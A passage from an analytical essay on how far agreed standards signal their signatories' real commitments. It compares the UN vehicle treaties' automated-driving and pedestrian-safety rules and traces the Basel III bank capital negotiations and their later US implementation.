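Presence is as informative as before, because the losses reduce both probabilities in the same proportion, but absence loses most of its evidential value. In the optional case, absence lowers the observer's estimate only from 0.3 to 0.27, so the observer should conclude very little from it.

Lack of evidence may be related to H, however, because only practices that developers already follow produce test results. If missing data removes 20 percent of clauses when H is true and 50 percent when it is false, the presence of an optional clause raises the probability of H to 0.47, and its absence lowers it to 0.16. The bias can also run the other way, since a committee may leave out a practice that everyone already follows because nobody thinks it is worth writing down. If the two percentages are swapped, the clause's presence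 slightly lowers the probability of H, to 0.26.

### Drafts, objections and reservations

An observer who knows why a clause is missing can infer much more from its absence. In the optional case, where half the clauses vanish for unrelated reasons, H stays at 0.30 if the minutes show that the committee ran out of time. If they show that a participant blocked the clause, H drops to 0.13, as it did before ordinary losses were included. Dated drafts help in a similar way, because they show that a clause present in March and missing in June was proposed and then removed.

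Objections can also be more believable than endorsements. Wolitzky's lecture on cheap talk makes the related point that a confession of the worst can be credible when everyone knows the sender wants to look good. A company that opposes a test because its product would fail has admitted something unflattering. Reservations, in which a party to an agreement formally excludes or modifies some of its terms, can be believable for the same reason, and they are more exact because they identify the terms. The same is true of the marked deviations in a national edition of an ISO standard.

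Even so, an objection does not reliably show why a participant opposes a clause. It may oppose a clause it could easily meet in order to trade its consent for something else, or because the measurement is poor. The stated reason helps to distinguish these cases, as does whether the objector drops the point once the drafters fix the measurement. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a company that opposes a clause may stay quiet to avoid embarrassment if it expects a rival to object.

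### The case for minimal texts

A defender of minimal texts can say that they were meant to set a minimum, not to reveal intentions. Once every major participant has accepted that outside testing is good practice, a company that skips it can no longer easily claim that the idea is eccentric or unworkable. Critics, customers and courts can cite a text written by the industry's own experts.

The shared vocabulary in an agreed minimum may be more useful to an outside observer than the minimum itself. If each developer defines "outside testing" for itself, an observer can't compare their announcements or tell when one is false. A common definition makes a company's later statement that it tests its models specific enough to check, which makes lying riskier. An optional text can therefore make other statements more informative, even if the text itself is cheap talk.

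Chiao and colleagues describe a case from the early 1990s, when the Video Electronics Standards Association, a standards group for computer makers, was preparing a design for faster graphics. Company representatives certified that they knew of no patent or other intellectual property that the design would infringe. After manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers that used it, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, Dell began telling other members that they were violating one of its patents. Dell settled in November 1995 and agreed not to enforce the patent against them. The certification was definite enough for a regulator to hold against Dell, even though it had not kept the patent out of the standard.

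### The case against them

Critics worry first about false reassurance. Suppose a regulator will inspect developers only if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that one of them isn't following the practice. Without a standard, it would put that chance at 70 percent and inspect. If it reads the standard correctly and sees that adoption is optional, it puts the chance at 64 percent and still inspects. If it mistakenly thinks adoption is binding, it puts the chance at 34 percent and doesn't inspect. The standard has then made the public less safe than no standard would have, even if every word in it is sound.

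Vague wording makes this worse because drafters can reach agreement with words that each side interprets differently. Chiao and colleagues note that patent rules in standards bodies commonly require "reasonable" and "non-discriminatory" licences and typically define neither term. In the illustration, vague wording makes a clause easier to accept for parties that would not follow it. If the clause passes 85 percent of the time when H is false, its presence raises the probability of H only from 0.30 to 0.31.

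The memory-chip company Rambus belonged to another standards group, JEDEC, from 1992 to 1996. JEDEC had a policy on disclosing patents, and an outsider could have assumed that members were disclosing theirs. Rambus disclosed only one patent filing and left out a critical one from 1990. Chiao and colleagues report internal emails about keeping that filing from the group. A trial court found fraud, but the appeals court read the policy's duty to disclose pending applications very narrowly and ruled for Rambus in 2003. Members had accepted the same policy for years without having to agree on what it required.

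An outsider can look for this kind of hidden disagreement by asking each of several participants whether the same concrete case meets the clause. If their answers differ, they have agreed on little beyond the wording.

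## Vehicle regulation: the same text adopted under two treaties

Vehicle regulation allows a closer comparison of binding and optional adoption than most fields, because a single UN forum runs two treaties, one from 1958 and the other from 1998. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), though Japan, China and the United States also take part. Officials from several dozen countries meet there to write vehicle rules, such as those for brakes, lamps and crash protection, and industry associations and other groups send experts to the drafting meetings. On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted rules for automated driving systems under both treaties.

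The 1958 Agreement produces "UN Regulations", and the 1998 Agreement produces "global technical regulations", or GTRs. Nobody has to follow a GTR until a government transposes it into domestic law, so before then it is a standard rather than a technical regulation, despite its name.

### Approval before sale, or certification by the manufacturer

EU countries use type approval, which requires a manufacturer to get written approval from a government authority before it can sell a vehicle or part. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer certifies that the product meets the law and the government checks afterwards.

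The 1958 Agreement is based on type approval and adds mutual recognition. If Germany and Japan both apply the UN Regulation that covers a lamp, a lamp approved in Germany can be sold in Japan without a second approval. Each country therefore relies on the judgment of the others' authorities.

However, joining the 1958 Agreement does not commit a country to every regulation made under it. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026 sets out the procedure for the automated-driving rules, which will become UN Regulation No. 185. Parties have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them do, which would take 13 of the current 62. Even if it passes, the regulation does not enter into force for a country that notifies its disagreement, or that agrees to the text but gives notice that it will not begin applying the regulation when it enters into force.

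The two treaties therefore differ most in what happens when a government does nothing. Under the 1958 Agreement, the regulation applies to a government that stays silent for six months, while under the 1998 Agreement a silent government's domestic law stays as it was.

The United States never joined the 1958 Agreement. Its vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gave two historical reasons in the Federal Register (2000), the US government's official journal. The forum had mainly been a place for European countries to develop common rules, and NHTSA's enforcement procedures prevented it from accepting the duty of mutual recognition. Amendments in 1995 made joining easier, but the US government wanted more changes. During talks with the existing members, it eventually decided that a new, parallel treaty would be better.

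NHTSA presented influence without obligation as a reason to join the new treaty, which few governments have done so plainly. It said membership would give the United States a vote and let it take the lead in shaping how strict vehicle safety rules are in other countries. Membership would also ensure that other countries considered American standards when they harmonised their rules. In the same notice, NHTSA stressed that the treaty obliges parties only to consider adopting a GTR, and only under certain circumstances.

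American consumer groups worried that the obligation was greater than it appeared. They told NHTSA that decisions made in Geneva might settle the outcome of later US rule-making before the public had any real say. The advocacy group Public Citizen wanted NHTSA to write its promises of public consultation into a binding regulation, because a new administration could easily drop a policy statement.

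### What a yes vote requires under the 1998 Agreement

The duties that follow a vote are in Article 7 of UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998). A party that votes for a GTR must submit it to its own process for adopting such rules and "shall seek to make a final decision expeditiously". What it must do next depends on the decision:

- If it adopts the GTR, it notifies the UN Secretary-General within 60 days and gives the date on which it will start applying the rule.
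- If it refuses, it gives notice within 60 days and states the basis for its decision.
- If it has not decided within a year, it reports on the steps it has taken and when it expects to decide, and it repeats the report every year until it does.

A country can also "accept" a GTR, which means letting compliant products into its market without changing its own law. The treaty sets no final deadline and no penalty. Parties that disagree about how the treaty applies are supposed to consult each other, and they may ask its Executive Committee to resolve the matter only if they all agree.

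A party that abstains has none of these obligations unless it later adopts the GTR, in which case it must give the same notice of adoption. A yes vote is therefore slightly more demanding than an abstention, because it commits the government to a domestic procedure and, if it decides against adoption, to giving a public reason. It is a slightly better signal than a yes vote in ISO, but it shows only that the government is willing to consider the text.

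The Executive Committee establishes a GTR by consensus, which here means that no party present and voting objects. An objector must send a written explanation within 60 days, or it counts as having voted in favour. Having to put reasons on record makes blocking a text slightly harder, which raises k in the earlier bargaining example.

Other clauses should reduce the pressure for a lowest-common-denominator text. Work under the treaty must not lead to lower safety in any party's territory, and the preamble recognises the right of governments to keep stricter rules. A GTR may also contain alternative levels of stringency, particularly for developing countries, and a party that adopts it states which level it has chosen. A reluctant country can therefore ask for a lower alternative level instead of seeking to weaken the main requirement.

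The preamble also says that parties intend to use GTRs as a basis for their own regulations, consistently with the WTO's treaty on technical barriers. A government whose own rules for self-driving cars depart from the GTR may therefore have to explain why. The WTO treaty's gap for online services would not exempt it, because cars are products.

### The votes of 24 June 2026

One informal working group wrote the automated-driving rules for both treaties. Its six co-chairs came from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in the last two years of drafting. Its parent body, the Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles (GRVA), reviewed both drafts and sent them to WP.29 for a vote.

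The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that archives the forum's papers, lists twelve parties in the consensus vote that established the GTR: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. AFP, in a story carried by CTV News, put the number in favour at 13, but the session report is the better source because it names each party. Both figures understate the number of countries behind the text, since the EU votes on behalf of its member states.

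AFP reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted under that treaty, all in favour. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to it, so they voted only on the GTR. The EU, Japan, South Korea and Australia voted on the GTR and also belong to the 1958 Agreement. Australia is an unusual member because it issues no type approvals of its own.

Each of the 1958 parties can still decline Regulation 185 until the end of January 2027, so AFP overstated the outcome when it reported that they had agreed "to implement the new rules". The GTR entered the registry on the day of the vote, but this changed no country's law.

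### What the two texts require

The forum's document WP.29/2026/137 contains the UN Regulation, and WP.29/2026/139 contains the GTR. UNECE describes them as identical sets of rules. They cover systems that can do all of the driving under defined conditions, such as motorway traffic in dry weather, but not driver assistance, in which a person must keep watching the road. The law firm Covington compared the two drafts in *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on its blog Inside Global Tech, and found that they share a technical foundation.

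The main requirement in both is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer writes it and must show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The other provisions mostly support that argument or test it once the vehicle is on the road.

| Provision | What both texts require | What determines its stringency in practice |
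|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough | How the reviewer defines a competent and careful driver, and how much evidence it demands |
| Safety management system | Audited company procedures that cover development, production and use on the road | How thorough the auditors are |
| Testing | Simulation, test tracks and real roads, with proof that the simulations are credible | Which driving situations the manufacturer chooses and the authority accepts |
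| Monitoring in service | Tracking the system's performance and reporting significant safety events | What the authority does with the reports |
| Data storage | A recorder for safety-related data from the system | Who can get the data, and how quickly |

Neither text relies much on numerical requirements. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft GTR. Typical clauses are qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the group's Japanese co-chair told WP.29 in March 2026 that both drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

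This approach does not fit well with Article 4 of the 1998 Agreement, which requires a GTR to include the test method by which a manufacturer demonstrates compliance. The automated-driving GTR specifies the kinds of testing the manufacturer must do and how credible the tests must be, but leaves much of their content to the manufacturer and the reviewing authority.

The most important difference between the two texts is who reviews the safety case. Under Regulation 185, a type-approval authority reviews it before the vehicle goes on sale. Under the GTR, a designated assessor may review it, depending on the country. At a drafting meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approvals. The United Kingdom answered that it covered only those that grant them. Since the text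 sets no pass mark, the authority that grants an approval effectively sets one, and mutual recognition extends its decision to the other countries that apply the regulation. A manufacturer could look for the most lenient authority, much as sponsors in Lerner and Tirole's model look for a lenient certifier.

The standard of a competent and careful driver could be demanding or require almost nothing, depending on how strictly an authority applied it. Richard Damm, who chaired GRVA, denied that bringing in all the big car markets had weakened the rules, telling AFP, "This regulation is not a compromise on safety." Damm had good reason to defend the result, but he also knew the drafts. Testing his denial would require an earlier draft with a stricter clause and a record of who had it removed.

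The missing numerical limits also have ordinary explanations. A robotaxi in a city centre and a lorry on a motorway face different dangers, so a single limit might suit neither. The drafters also needed a text that worked with both type approval and self-certification, and the carmakers' international association, OICA, praised the drafts for bridging the two systems. An outsider who sees only the final text cannot tell these reasons apart from a reluctance to accept limits.

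In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". According to the session report, some experts asked whether a driving system would then have to respond to insects, while others noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. With the vote a month away, the experts agreed to return to the proposal in July, so the absence of animals from the definition does not mean that they rejected it.

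In October 2026, the European Commission circulated candidate amendments to both texts that include an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission may have thought of this plan only after June, so the proposal does not show that anyone blocked it earlier. The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, so the comparison between the two treaties will continue.

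### What the pair can and cannot show about obligation

The theory discussed earlier predicts that comparable participants will write stricter texts when adoption is optional. The events of June 2026 look at first like a test of this, because a binding text and an optional text on the same subject were adopted on the same day. The two texts were equally strict, which might suggest that obligation makes no difference.

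That conclusion would be a mistake, because the same people wrote both texts and meant them to match. Canada's representative told the committee that the group had worked on the idea of adopting the same technical requirements under both agreements. Suppose that the 1958 parties alone would have accepted stringency of up to 5 on a ten-point scale, and the 1998 parties alone up to 8. A group that must write one text for both will stop at 5. It will also stop at 5 if both sets of parties would have accepted at most 5. The published texts therefore show only the lower limit, but the prediction is about the gap between the two limits.

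The advantages of matching texts may have outweighed any wish for a stricter GTR. A manufacturer can prepare one safety case for many markets, and the drafters avoid negotiating twice. A fairer test of the prediction would need two groups that worked separately, or a subject on which the two texts later diverged.

The pair is more useful for studying what happens after adoption. Since the requirements are the same, differences in wording cannot explain why one country applies them and another doesn't. By early 2027, the UN will have a list of the 1958 parties that declined Regulation 185, and in later years the notifications under Article 7 will show which of the other countries adopted the GTR. But countries chose which treaties to join. The United States stayed out of the 1958 Agreement because it did not want mutual recognition, so a low adoption rate among the 1998-only countries might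 reflect their reluctance to take on obligations rather than the absence of an obligation. Von Stein debated the same problem with Simmons and Hopkins in the case of the IMF.

### Two yes votes with different prospects

The United States and China co-chaired the drafting group and voted for the GTR, but they appear likely to do quite different things with it.

China's government presents the GTR as largely its own work. In *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports that China led the drafting of the core contents, shared test and real-use data, and submitted dozens of technical proposals. But according to the session reports, China was one of six co-chairs, and several participants stressed shared ownership of the result. Xinhua's account is better evidence that Beijing wants credit for the text than that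 it dominated the drafting.

China was also preparing a compulsory rule at home. In January 2026, its representative told GRVA that the national regulation would follow the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions. By the week of the vote, the industry ministry had finished its draft and sent it for approval, according to *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The ministry says the national standard covers all of the GTR's core technical content. The standard adds rules on training users and separate minimum safety requirements for vehicles that sometimes hand control back to a driver and for more autonomous ones. It also adds a uniform set of test scenarios, which the GTR lacks.

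Those additions to the domestic draft show that China was willing to require more than the GTR does, which the vote could not have revealed. China did not need its fellow drafters to accept uniform scenarios, because it could put them in its own law. The draft will bind Chinese manufacturers if it passes.

The United States followed the procedure expected under the treaty. In January 2026, NHTSA published the draft GTR for 30 days of public comment. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the requirements were technically feasible, whether they conflicted with existing US standards, and how adoption might affect innovation. NHTSA sought comments to inform the US position on the GTR and any future domestic action. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving at the time.

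The law firm Covington saw the request for comments as a sign of growing alignment with the international text, but Sidley, another law firm, wrote in March that the United States "almost certainly will not" transpose it. Sidley's view has a legal basis that Covington's lacks. Federal law requires US vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, so that a manufacturer can certify its own product and the government can check the result. Someone has to judge whether the evidence in a safety case is good enough, and under self-certification no authority does so before the vehicle goes on sale.

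If Sidley is right, the United States gave up very little with its vote, because US law already made the text unlikely to apply at home. The vote could still help American companies that want to sell self-driving cars abroad under rules their own engineers helped to write. Sidley also thinks the GTR may influence what US regulators consider good evidence and increase the pressure to bring American rules into line. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over self-driving vehicles.

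The treaty will eventually provide better evidence than the vote of whether the United States will adopt the GTR. If the United States has neither adopted nor refused it by 24 June 2027, it must submit a status report within the following 60 days, describing the steps it has taken and giving an expected date for a decision. A report with a proposed rule and a date would suggest that adoption is more likely. A report that only describes continuing study would add little to the evidence from the vote.

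### Pedestrian safety and the veto against a weaker text

In an older dispute, a country used an optional forum in a way that the usual account of consensus does not predict. GTR No. 9, which the forum established in 2008, sets requirements for the front of a car to reduce harm to pedestrians it hits. In one of its tests, a model human head, called a headform, strikes the car where a pedestrian's head might.

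WP.29's working party on passive safety, GRSP, spent years on an amendment concerning the headform test, and the Executive Committee was due to vote on it in March 2021. According to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR 9*, the United States asked for a delay because its experts had concluded earlier that year that the amendment would make the head protection requirement less strict. It pointed out that at least three more amendments were pending or planned, one of which might make the tests stricter, and asked why the committee should loosen the rule only to tighten it again soon.

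The EU's representative replied that the request undermined a consensus that experts had reached after more than six years of discussion. She said the United States had held a formal reservation on the proposal since 2012 and had been asked in 2015 to explain its position, but had supplied nothing to support it until that meeting. GRSP, she added, had already examined the technical points at length without endorsing them, and letting one party reopen finished work at the last moment would allow any party to stop any text.

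She also rejected the claim that the amendment weakened the rule. The amendment's provisions came from UN Regulation No. 127, the equivalent text under the 1958 Agreement, and no party had raised concerns about that regulation's safety level. The United States used the same fact to argue that a delay would do no harm, because the 1958 countries already applied the change.

Canada suggested waiting until June. After repeated consultations, the chair concluded that there was not enough support for consensus, and the committee postponed the vote. By June 2021, the sponsors had withdrawn the proposal. When GRSP returned to the subject in May 2022, nobody had new information and it could not restart the discussion. It gave the number "Amendment 3" to a different proposal, on devices that deploy to protect pedestrians.

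The United States never had to cast a formal objection, so the rule that an objector must explain itself in writing never applied. It did give its reasons in the meeting, but it only had to ask for more time to stop the amendment. Requiring written reasons will do little to deter blocking in a forum where participants can block a text before the vote.

At the time, the United States had not adopted GTR No. 9. NHTSA first proposed doing so in September 2024, about sixteen years after the forum established the regulation, and manufacturers are not bound until the agency issues a final rule. Because the 2008 decision needed consensus, the United States cannot have maintained an objection to it. If it voted yes rather than abstaining, it was under a promise throughout those years to seek an expeditious decision on adoption. Consumer groups had feared in 1999 that Geneva would settle American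 rules in advance, but GTR No. 9 gave them little reason for that fear.

The records do not show why the United States was willing to give up goodwill to defend a rule it did not apply. It may have expected to apply the rule later and wanted a strong text to start from. The 2024 proposal fits this explanation, although it came three years after the dispute. NHTSA's engineers may also have believed that the amendment would lead to worse head injuries, in which case they behaved like the drafters described earlier who care about being right. The EU's complaint about timing suggests a less flattering explanation, that the United States had neglected the issue for years and needed time to catch up. More than one of these explanations may be true.

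The dispute also shows that consensus can protect a strict text as well as prevent one. In the earlier bargaining example, blocking a text left the group with no standard, but when a standard already exists, blocking an amendment leaves the old text in place. Imagine five countries whose preferred levels of stringency are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and an existing rule at 6. The two strictest countries will block a cut to 5, and the other three will block an increase to 7. Under consensus, a rule anywhere between 2 and 9 cannot be changed. If four of the five votes are enough to amend it, only a rule between 4 and 7 cannot be changed.

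The least willing participant therefore has the most power when a forum writes its first text on a subject. Afterwards, the most demanding participant can keep what the forum has agreed, but nobody can easily improve it, so a weak first text is harder to correct than its drafters may expect. This matters for automated driving because the group plans to add detail in later rounds.

After the withdrawal, the two treaties had different texts on the same test. If the American experts were right about stringency, the optional GTR was stricter than the binding UN Regulation, as the theory predicts. But the texts differed because one of the 1998 parties refused a change that the 1958 countries had already made, not because the 1998 parties accepted a stricter rule they could ignore, as in the theory. And if the EU was right, there was no difference in safety to explain. This is one disputed case,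 so it offers only slight support for the prediction.

### Why adoption counts are hard to compare

The automated-driving rules are GTR No. 26, so the parties have adopted about one GTR a year since the 1998 Agreement took effect in August 2000. The UN secretariat has kept a public status document since 2007 to monitor the notifications that Article 7 requires. The United States and China also each submitted a status report on their own implementation of GTRs in November 2024, according to the document list on GlobalAutoRegs, and Russia did so in 2019. Several features of the treaty make the number of GTRs a country has transposed a misleading measure of how seriously it takes the forum.

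First, a country can adopt a rule that was its own to begin with. Any party may put its existing regulations on a list of candidates for future GTRs, and a one-third vote is enough if it includes the EU, Japan or the United States. In September 2025, the United States asked to keep several of its standards on the list for another five years, including those on lamps, car brakes, tyres and child restraints. If the forum built a GTR on the American brake standard, the United States could adopt it and change almost nothing. Its count of adopted GTRs would rise by one, the same as for a country that had to redesign its brake rules. Downs and colleagues' distinction between compliance and depth applies here.

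Anyone counting adoptions also has to decide how to treat delay. A country still considering a GTR after sixteen years and a country that refused it in the first year have both adopted nothing, but the one that refused had to give a reason. NHTSA says countries incorporate "parts or all" of a GTR, and partial adoption is also hard to count. So is acceptance, since a country can open its market to compliant products without transposing anything.

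Covington expects the EU to bring the automated-driving rules into its type-approval system through Regulation 185, under the other treaty. The EU's pedestrian rules likewise have a counterpart in Regulation 127. A tally of formal adoptions under the 1998 Agreement could therefore show little EU action on a text whose requirements European manufacturers already have to meet. A fair comparison would record, for each country, whether manufacturers must meet a requirement, by what date, and whether they already had to before the GTR existed.

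## Bank capital rules: negotiating records and later implementation

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes capital standards for large banks, but its members do not have to apply them. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, which are rich economies, founded it in 1974. By March 2025 it had 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors. Under the 1998 vehicle agreement, a government that votes for a text must consider adopting it. Basel members have made no such promise, but they expect one another to write the standards into domestic rules, so they are under more pressure than a national body that votes for an ISO text.

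Basel also has two sources of evidence that are missing for the vehicle forum. American auditors have read the US negotiators' internal papers, and the Committee publishes reviews of whether its members' laws match its standards.

### What the standards require

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to repay, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Suppose a bank makes loans of 100, funded by 92 of deposits and 8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors lose nothing. If they fail to repay 10, the capital is gone and someone else has to cover the remaining 2.

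Capital costs a bank more than borrowing, so a bank usually prefers to hold less of it than the public would like. Each participant therefore gains by deviating from the rules, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about compliance applies here.

Regulators set a bank's capital requirement as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. A loan of 100 with a risk weight of 65 percent counts as 65, so the bank needs less capital for it than for a loan of the same size that counts in full. The regulator sets the weights under the standardised approach, while the internal-models approach lets the bank estimate the risk from its own data, within limits.

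In 2013, the Committee reported that internal models had made large banks' figures hard to compare. It responded with the final Basel III standards, which restrict the models. Members agreed on most of the standards in December 2017, and in January 2019 they finished the part on market risk, the risk of losses from changes in the prices of assets a bank trades.

### What auditors found in the American files

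The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated how American officials had negotiated this package. For *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), GAO analysed nearly 600 internal documents from January 2011 to January 2019, including briefing notes, talking points and emails. It interviewed officials from the four American members: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It also interviewed the Committee's secretariat but could not see the Committee's nonpublic documents.

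GAO completed a sensitive version of its report in December 2024 and a public one in March 2025. The public version omits statements about the positions the Americans took on specific reforms and what they did to advance them, because the agencies had classed this information as controlled. Readers can still compare American priorities with the final text, but can't see who opposed the Americans or what either side gave up.

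The American members mainly wanted to make banks' capital ratios easier to compare and to move certain standards for foreign banks closer to rules that American banks already had to meet. For example, they sought an extra buffer for the world's largest banks on top of the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk. The United States already had a similar buffer, and the final package included one.

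This fits the earlier prediction that a participant using a standard against its rivals will favour strict clauses that its own side already meets. It also fits a less self-interested motive, since officials who believe their own rule prevents bank failures would want other countries to adopt it too. Evidence that distinguishes these motives is most likely to be in the withheld passages.

### The output floor

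The output floor limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. If the standardised approach gives risk-weighted assets of 100, the bank's models may not bring the total below 72.5. Large American banks that use internal models already faced a tougher limit. The Collins Amendment, a 2010 law, requires them to meet their capital ratios under the standardised approach as well, which in effect sets the floor at 100.

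| Total from the bank's own models | Total that counts with the Basel floor | Total that counts under the existing US rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72.5 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 110 | 110 | 110 |

If a bank must hold capital equal to 10 percent of the total, the bank in the first row needs 6 without any floor, 7.25 with the Basel floor and 10 in the United States. The comparison is approximate because the American and Basel standardised approaches differ in detail, but the Basel floor required little extra capital from American banks and could require a great deal from foreign banks that relied on models.

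Secretariat officials told GAO that negotiations over the floor delayed the 2017 package by a year. The delay fits the prediction that committees take longer when more money depends on the outcome, although GAO does not identify who held out.

### Credit ratings and government debt

Consensus in the Basel Committee means broad agreement among members, without a simple majority vote. When a working group could not agree, it sent the options to a more senior group or asked that group for guidance. The hardest questions could reach the governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee. If they could not agree either, the Committee could allow national discretion, which lets each jurisdiction choose among agreed alternatives.

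The Basel Committee let each member country decide whether to use external credit ratings in its capital rules. US law prohibits regulators from relying on these ratings in their capital rules, while most other members use them. In 2014, the Committee proposed removing the ratings for all members. Many commenters objected, so it restored them and wrote a second method for countries that cannot or do not want to use them.

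Under the second method, a loan to a company normally has a risk weight of 100 percent. The weight falls to 65 percent if the bank judges the company to be "investment grade", meaning able to meet its financial obligations, and if the company or its parent has publicly traded securities. A 2015 draft set this lower weight at 75 percent. According to Federal Reserve officials, the Committee found that 65 percent was closer to the result in countries that use ratings.

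The alternative methods allowed the Committee to keep a detailed standard that the United States could lawfully transpose, instead of adopting a weaker, lowest-common-denominator text for everyone. But they somewhat reduced comparability, which was the main purpose of the package.

The Committee and the governors could not, however, reach consensus on banks' holdings of government debt, so they left the existing standard unchanged. As in the dispute over pedestrian safety, members who preferred the old rule needed only to prevent agreement on a new one.

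GAO's account shows that members tried and failed to agree on a change. The final text contains no sign of this disagreement, so a reader might assume that the Committee had considered the old treatment and found it satisfactory. National discretion may have worked for ratings because members wanted similar amounts of capital and differed over how to calculate them. For government debt, they probably disagreed about the amount itself.

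### What changed between the drafts and the final text

The Committee published 13 consultation papers on the package and received about 750 comment letters, 18 percent of them from the United States. The Federal Reserve also arranged five meetings with the largest American banks between February 2015 and June 2016. The drafts are public, so outsiders can see which requirements became weaker.

One example is the capital standard for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, errors and lawsuits. The standard multiplies a measure of a bank's income by a percentage that rises with the bank's size. The Committee cut the highest percentage from 29 in a 2016 draft to 18 in the final text. It also relaxed a test that trading desks must pass to use internal models without holding extra capital, lowering the required correlation between a desk's actual results and its model's predictions from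 0.825 in the draft to 0.80 in the final text.

Weakening of this kind could result from bargaining or from better data. In 2015, the Committee tested a draft of its standardised approach to market risk and found that it produced charges almost nine times as high as internal models did. A gap that large suggests the draft was faulty, and the Committee adjusted it. GAO gives no comparable reason in its public account for the lower correlation threshold, so bargaining could explain that change.

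Not all the changes favoured banks. In 2016, the Committee proposed letting banks that earn most of their income from fees exclude much of that income when calculating operational risk, but it removed this concession from the final standard.

### The United States after the agreement

The final standards were supposed to apply from January 2023, with five years to phase in some elements. American regulators published their first proposal that July. It would have applied to all banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and it included the 72.5 percent floor.

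The original American proposal went beyond the Basel minimum in several places, a practice bankers call gold-plating. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the American proposals, lists risk weights 20 percentage points above the Basel level for home mortgages and 10 points above for other retail loans. The regulators estimated that capital requirements for the affected bank holding companies would rise by 16 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). A revised plan in 2024 cut the estimated increase to 9 percent for the largest banks.

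Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the proposal's failure to opposition from Congress, the banking industry and Federal Reserve governors. On 19 March 2026, the regulators withdrew it and published a new one. The Federal Reserve Board approved the new proposal by six votes to one, with Michael Barr dissenting.

The regulators were unusually open about treating Basel as optional. They said they would follow its standards only where this made requirements more consistent and sensitive to risk, did not conflict with US law, and was "appropriate for U.S. banking organizations", as quoted in Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). But the Federal Reserve (2026) also described the proposal as implementing the final components of Basel III.

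The table compares some of its main departures with the Basel text.

| Subject | Final Basel III standard | US proposal of March 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models for credit risk | Allowed, with limits | Not allowed | Stricter |
| High-quality infrastructure-type projects already in operation | Special weight of 80 percent | No special weight | Stricter |
| Output floor | 72.5 percent | None | Looser in form |
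| Investment-grade companies, where regulators don't use ratings | 65 percent if the company or its parent has listed securities | 65 percent without the listing condition | Looser |
| Operational risk from investment management and similar services | Counts in full | Reduced by 70 percent | Looser |

An output floor would have very little modelling to restrain under the proposal, which ends the use of internal models for credit and operational risk and keeps them only for market risk. The missing floor is therefore a less serious departure than it looks, even though American officials had worked to strengthen the floor in Basel.

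The regulators' own estimates show that the floor would make little difference. Only nine large, internationally active American banking groups would have to follow the whole proposal. Together they would have risk-weighted assets of $7,820 billion, of which market risk accounts for $546 billion, or 7 percent. Even if models reduced that part to zero, the total would fall only to 93 percent of its starting value, far above the 72.5 percent floor. The $546 billion may reflect some modelling, but the market-risk figure under the standardised approach would have to be about five times as large before the floor could affect the nine banks as a group. An individual bank with an exceptionally large trading business could come closer to the limit.

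Anyone assessing the United States with a checklist of adopted clauses would mark it down for the missing floor and could overlook its stricter rule on credit models. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* also describes the proposal as stricter than Basel in some respects and looser in others.

The listing condition is a clearer case of influence without obligation. American officials told GAO that they had been mainly responsible for ensuring that Basel had a workable method that didn't rely on ratings. The 2023 proposal copied the resulting condition, and pension funds and investment companies complained that it penalised borrowers without listed securities. The 2026 proposal dropped the condition, so even a clause that the Committee wrote largely to accommodate the United States did not reliably predict what the United States would do.

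The new proposal would raise the requirement for common equity, the highest-quality form of capital, by 1.4 percent for the nine groups that would have to apply it in full. The Federal Reserve was also proposing changes to its stress tests and to the surcharge on the biggest banks. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) reports that, with those changes included, the requirement would fall by 4.8 percent.

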